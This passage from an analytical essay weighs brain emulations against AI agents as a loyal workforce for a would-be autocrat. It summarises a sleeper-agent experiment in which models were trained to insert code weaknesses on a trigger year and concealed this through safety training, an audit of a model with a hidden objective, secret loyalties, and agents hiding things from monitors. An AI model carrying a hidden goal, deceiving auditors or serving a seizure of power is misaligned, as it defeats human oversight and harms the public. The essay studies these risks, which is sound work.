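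An operator could try to cut the cost by recording what a copy does and training an ordinary AI model to imitate her. The model might answer routine questions as she would. But it would be a simulation, like the language model trained on somebody's diary, and it might not behave like her in a crisis that the recordings didn't cover. A ruler who had scanned her for her loyalty couldn't be sure that the model would stay loyal in such a crisis.

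Agents also avoid the problem of finding enough templates. A single model learns from text on law, medicine, engineering and most other subjects, so it has at least some knowledge of nearly all of the 867 occupations in the American list. It is weaker on tacit knowledge. Few people have written down how a good fitter can tell from the sound that a pump is about to fail, but an emulation of the fitter would have that skill. Agents could learn some tacit knowledge from recordings of people at work, if those people agreed to be recorded.

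Using one model for everything brings back the problem of shared mistakes. A ruler with fifty templates could put eleven different people on a panel. In 2026 he could have chosen from only a handful of leading AI models, trained on much of the same text, so their errors might overlap a good deal.

### Consent, suppliers and the people who build the system

Scanning destroys the brain, so a ruler needs somebody who agrees to be scanned after death, somebody willing to die for the scan, or a victim. A person who agrees can set conditions beforehand. Training an AI model requires no comparable agreement. Millions of people wrote the text the model learns from, and few of them could have stopped the training by refusing.

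However, the supplier of the agents can refuse to provide them. Carvalho warns that a few companies could become powerful enough to cause the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to AI it depends on. If a ruler replaced his officials with agents rented from abroad, a foreign company or the government that regulates it might be able to shut down his ministries in an afternoon. He would be safer if he owned the model and the computers. An emulation's saved state has the same advantage, provided he can get chips and power.

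Both workforces take a lot of cooperation to build. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and technicians would have to cut, stain and image all of it. If each cubic millimetre took them an hour and a half, one scan would take 1.8 million hours, or about a year's work for 900 people. Fifty templates would take 45,000 person-years unless machines did most of the handling. Such a project would be hard to hide, and the technicians could walk out before the first copy ran.

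AI companies currently need many researchers, some of whom would object if they found a colleague building a secret loyalty into an AI system. Forethought expects this protection to weaken as AI takes over the research, because a few executives could then direct the work without telling anyone. An emulation laboratory might lose the same protection once its copied scientists could run the scanning machines. In both cases, people have the most influence over the project before it succeeds.

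### Motives and refusal

A ruler choosing a person to copy can look at forty years of her behavior, and may know, for example, that she stayed at her post during a flood and turned down a bribe. An AI agent has no such history. Its developers can test it far more than anyone could test a person, but it was trained to produce good answers and may have learned to look good in tests.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The bad behaviour survived the usual methods for making models safe, especially in the largest models. Training against examples of it sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger better and hide the behaviour the rest of the time. The experiment shows that a ruler's engineers could give him a model that served someone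 else, but not how often a hidden motive would arise by accident, because the researchers planted this one on purpose.

Auditors can sometimes catch such a model. In a 2025 exercise led by Samuel Marks, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded within three days. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The result supports Forethought's proposal to give auditors full access. It also favours agents over emulations, because auditors have no complete record of what formed a person's loyalties, such as the conversations that made a general want to betray the president.

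Agents refuse orders when their training leads them to, and the owner can often change that. AI companies already keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which have few of the public versions' restrictions. A ruler who got hold of one would have a worker with little tendency to refuse. Nobody knows how to remove a template's conscience, so for an emulated workforce he would have to find someone to copy who had no conscience, or whose conscience allowed what he wanted.

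But if refusal depends on training, a constitutional government can also train agents to refuse. It could require every agent in the police to refuse orders to arrest members of parliament without a warrant, test the agents on thousands of cases and publish the results. No country can do this with human police officers. The rule would need to cover difficult cases, such as two courts disagreeing about whether a warrant is valid, and Forethought admits that nobody yet knows how to write such rules well. A ruler who controlled the training could still remove the rule.

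### Pooling what copies learn

Two branches of the same emulation have no known way to combine what they have learned. Agents that run on the same model do, because engineers know the rule by which the model learns. A model's knowledge sits in a long list of numbers called weights. Suppose n agents start with the same weights θ and do different jobs. For each agent, the training program works out a direction gᵢ in which changing the weights would increase its errors. It then averages these directions and moves all the weights a small step the opposite way:

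new weights = θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + ... + gₙ)/n,

where η sets the size of the step. Every agent then gets the new weights, and the process starts again. Companies already train models on thousands of chips in this way. It works because the agents combine their changes after every small step. If two of them trained separately for a year and somebody then averaged their weights, one might undo what the other had learned, much as merging the two branches of the grid engineer would.

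Agents can also pool knowledge more simply, by saving records of their work and training one model on all of them. Dwarkesh expects a central AI to go further and exchange internal representations with its copies without first turning them into words. He imagines a company run almost as if by a single mind, in which no employee has aims of its own. A hardware engineer with thirty years' experience replied in the comments that he found this wholly unconvincing.

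For a ruler, pooling would solve part of the problem that Hayek described. If an agent learned on Monday how farmers in one district were hiding grain, agents in every district could know by Tuesday. But pooling would also create a new danger, because whoever controlled the next update could change the habits of the entire civil service overnight. The engineer who installed it would be as important to the ruler as the commander of his guard.

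### Moral and legal standing

Like the person it copies, an accurate emulation would remember a childhood, plead for its life and presumably feel pain. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 emulation roadmap, has argued that we should assume an emulation may have the same mental properties as the brain it reproduces, and treat it accordingly. If he is right, running a million copies that cannot leave is slavery. The case is less clear for AI agents, because philosophers disagree about whether any AI system could be conscious. An agent's claims about its feelings are poor evidence, since it learned to talk from people who have feelings.

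No country gives either kind of worker the rights of a person. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, though it is unclear whether the ban would cover an emulated human. A ruler might still find agents less troublesome, because foreign governments would be more likely to impose sanctions over enslaved copies of a known woman, especially if her children were asking for her release. The guards at the data centre might also come to sympathise with her.

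### Which comes first

When Hanson published *The Age of Em* in 2016, he expected emulations to arrive well before AI that could do most human jobs. AI researchers he had asked typically said their fields had come 5% to 10% of the way to human ability in the previous twenty years, which implied another two to four centuries. AI has advanced much faster than that since 2016, and nobody has yet emulated a mouse brain. Most people who compare the two technologies now expect capable AI agents to come first.

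If they are right, there may be little work for emulations. By the time a government could scan its best grid engineer, it might already have agents that ran the grid better for a thousandth of the price. Hanson's economic argument for copying people holds only if nothing else can do the same work for less. A ruler would then want an emulation only if he needed a particular person, for her memories, loyalty or name.

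Capable AI could also make emulation arrive sooner. It could trace neurons through brain images, design experiments and find errors in the models, which would remove much of the human labour. But neurons grown in a dish would still need months to mature. Researchers would also still have to preserve tissue before examining a synapse closely, so each sample would show only one moment, and they would need a great many samples to learn how a synapse changes over a day. They would also want to emulate a mouse successfully before killing a person to scan their brain. If they needed three rounds of cell experiments lasting two months each, six months of work on mice and a year to scan the first human brain, the project would take two years even if nothing went wrong.

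Emulations could still become important before AI agents if governments agreed to stop developing more capable AI but allowed brain research to continue. Copied people would then be the best substitute for human officials that a ruler could legally build. The agreement would have to last until emulation was developed. If that took twenty years and the agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of lasting long enough. If the yearly chance of collapse were 10%, that would fall to about 12%.

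Whether emulation arrives before or after advanced AI affects how suddenly a copied workforce would appear. Peter Eckersley and Sandberg argued in 2013 that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects more gradual. If a government emulated its first official when each copy needed 10,000 chips, it could run only a few copies, at great expense, and everybody else would have years to react. If emulation came only after AI companies had made computing power cheap and abundant, the same government might start a million copies in the first week.

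### Whether emulation research does harm

Some people who worry about AI would like emulation to come first because an emulated person would begin with human values. Others think the attempt is dangerous because a project must get nearly everything right before it can emulate a person, but could produce useful parts much earlier, such as an accurate account of how neurons learn. AI companies could use those parts in systems that need not resemble any person. An unfinished project would then have sped up AI without producing a trustworthy mind. Nick Bostrom made a version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), warning that emulation research might instead lead to AI based partly on the brain but without human motives.

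Shortcuts in building emulations would add to the danger. If researchers can't measure how a certain kind of synapse changes, they may train a neural network to fill the gap. The resulting emulation might work well and still think less and less like the original person as its learning diverged from hers. An emulation that seemed just like her for the first hour could think like somebody else a month later, when it might already control a ministry.

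One reply is that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience lately. The idea of a neural network came from the brain, but engineers developed most of the recent advances without drawing on neuroscience. If that continues, a modest emulation project would hardly affect the speed of AI progress. The critics answer that brain research has not yet advanced far enough to offer much worth borrowing, and that this would change if a project came close to success. Past experience cannot settle the question because no project has come close.

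Another reply distinguishes between kinds of research. In a 2023 essay, "Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective", the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued for mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks maps would be especially useful for understanding the older parts of the brain that give people their drives, including the social instincts that make them care about others, and that this knowledge could help people design safer AI. A research team might also try to build an emulation without long-term learning. That would give AI companies less to copy, but the emulation could not learn a civil servant's job.

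### Emulated officials in charge of agents

The two workforces might also work together. A ruler who didn't trust his AI agents could use copies of a trusted official to check their work. The copies would probably make different mistakes from the agents, so they might notice things that another agent would miss. They would also understand what the ruler meant by an order, to the extent that any human subordinate does.

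She would have far too much to read, though. An agent writing 180,000 tokens an hour produces about 135,000 words, while a person reading 250 words a minute reads 15,000 words an hour, so it would take nine copies working at ordinary human speed to read everything one agent wrote. If the ruler had a million agents and wanted to check one word in every 10,000, he would need 900 copies. At $20,000 an hour each, they would cost about $158 billion a year. Some 3,800 people working 40-hour weeks could do the same reading for less than $1 billion a year, at $100 an hour each.

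The ruler would presumably let other agents choose what the copies read, which would cost less but require him to trust those agents not to hide anything. A ruler who could find 3,800 reliable people would not need to emulate anyone, so the copies would appeal mainly to one who trusted almost nobody, and he might prefer to scan himself. Copies of him would know what he wanted better than any official could, and one of them could take over when he died, avoiding al-Salih's problem of an heir whom the guards disliked. But his copies would also share the desire for power that led him to become ruler.
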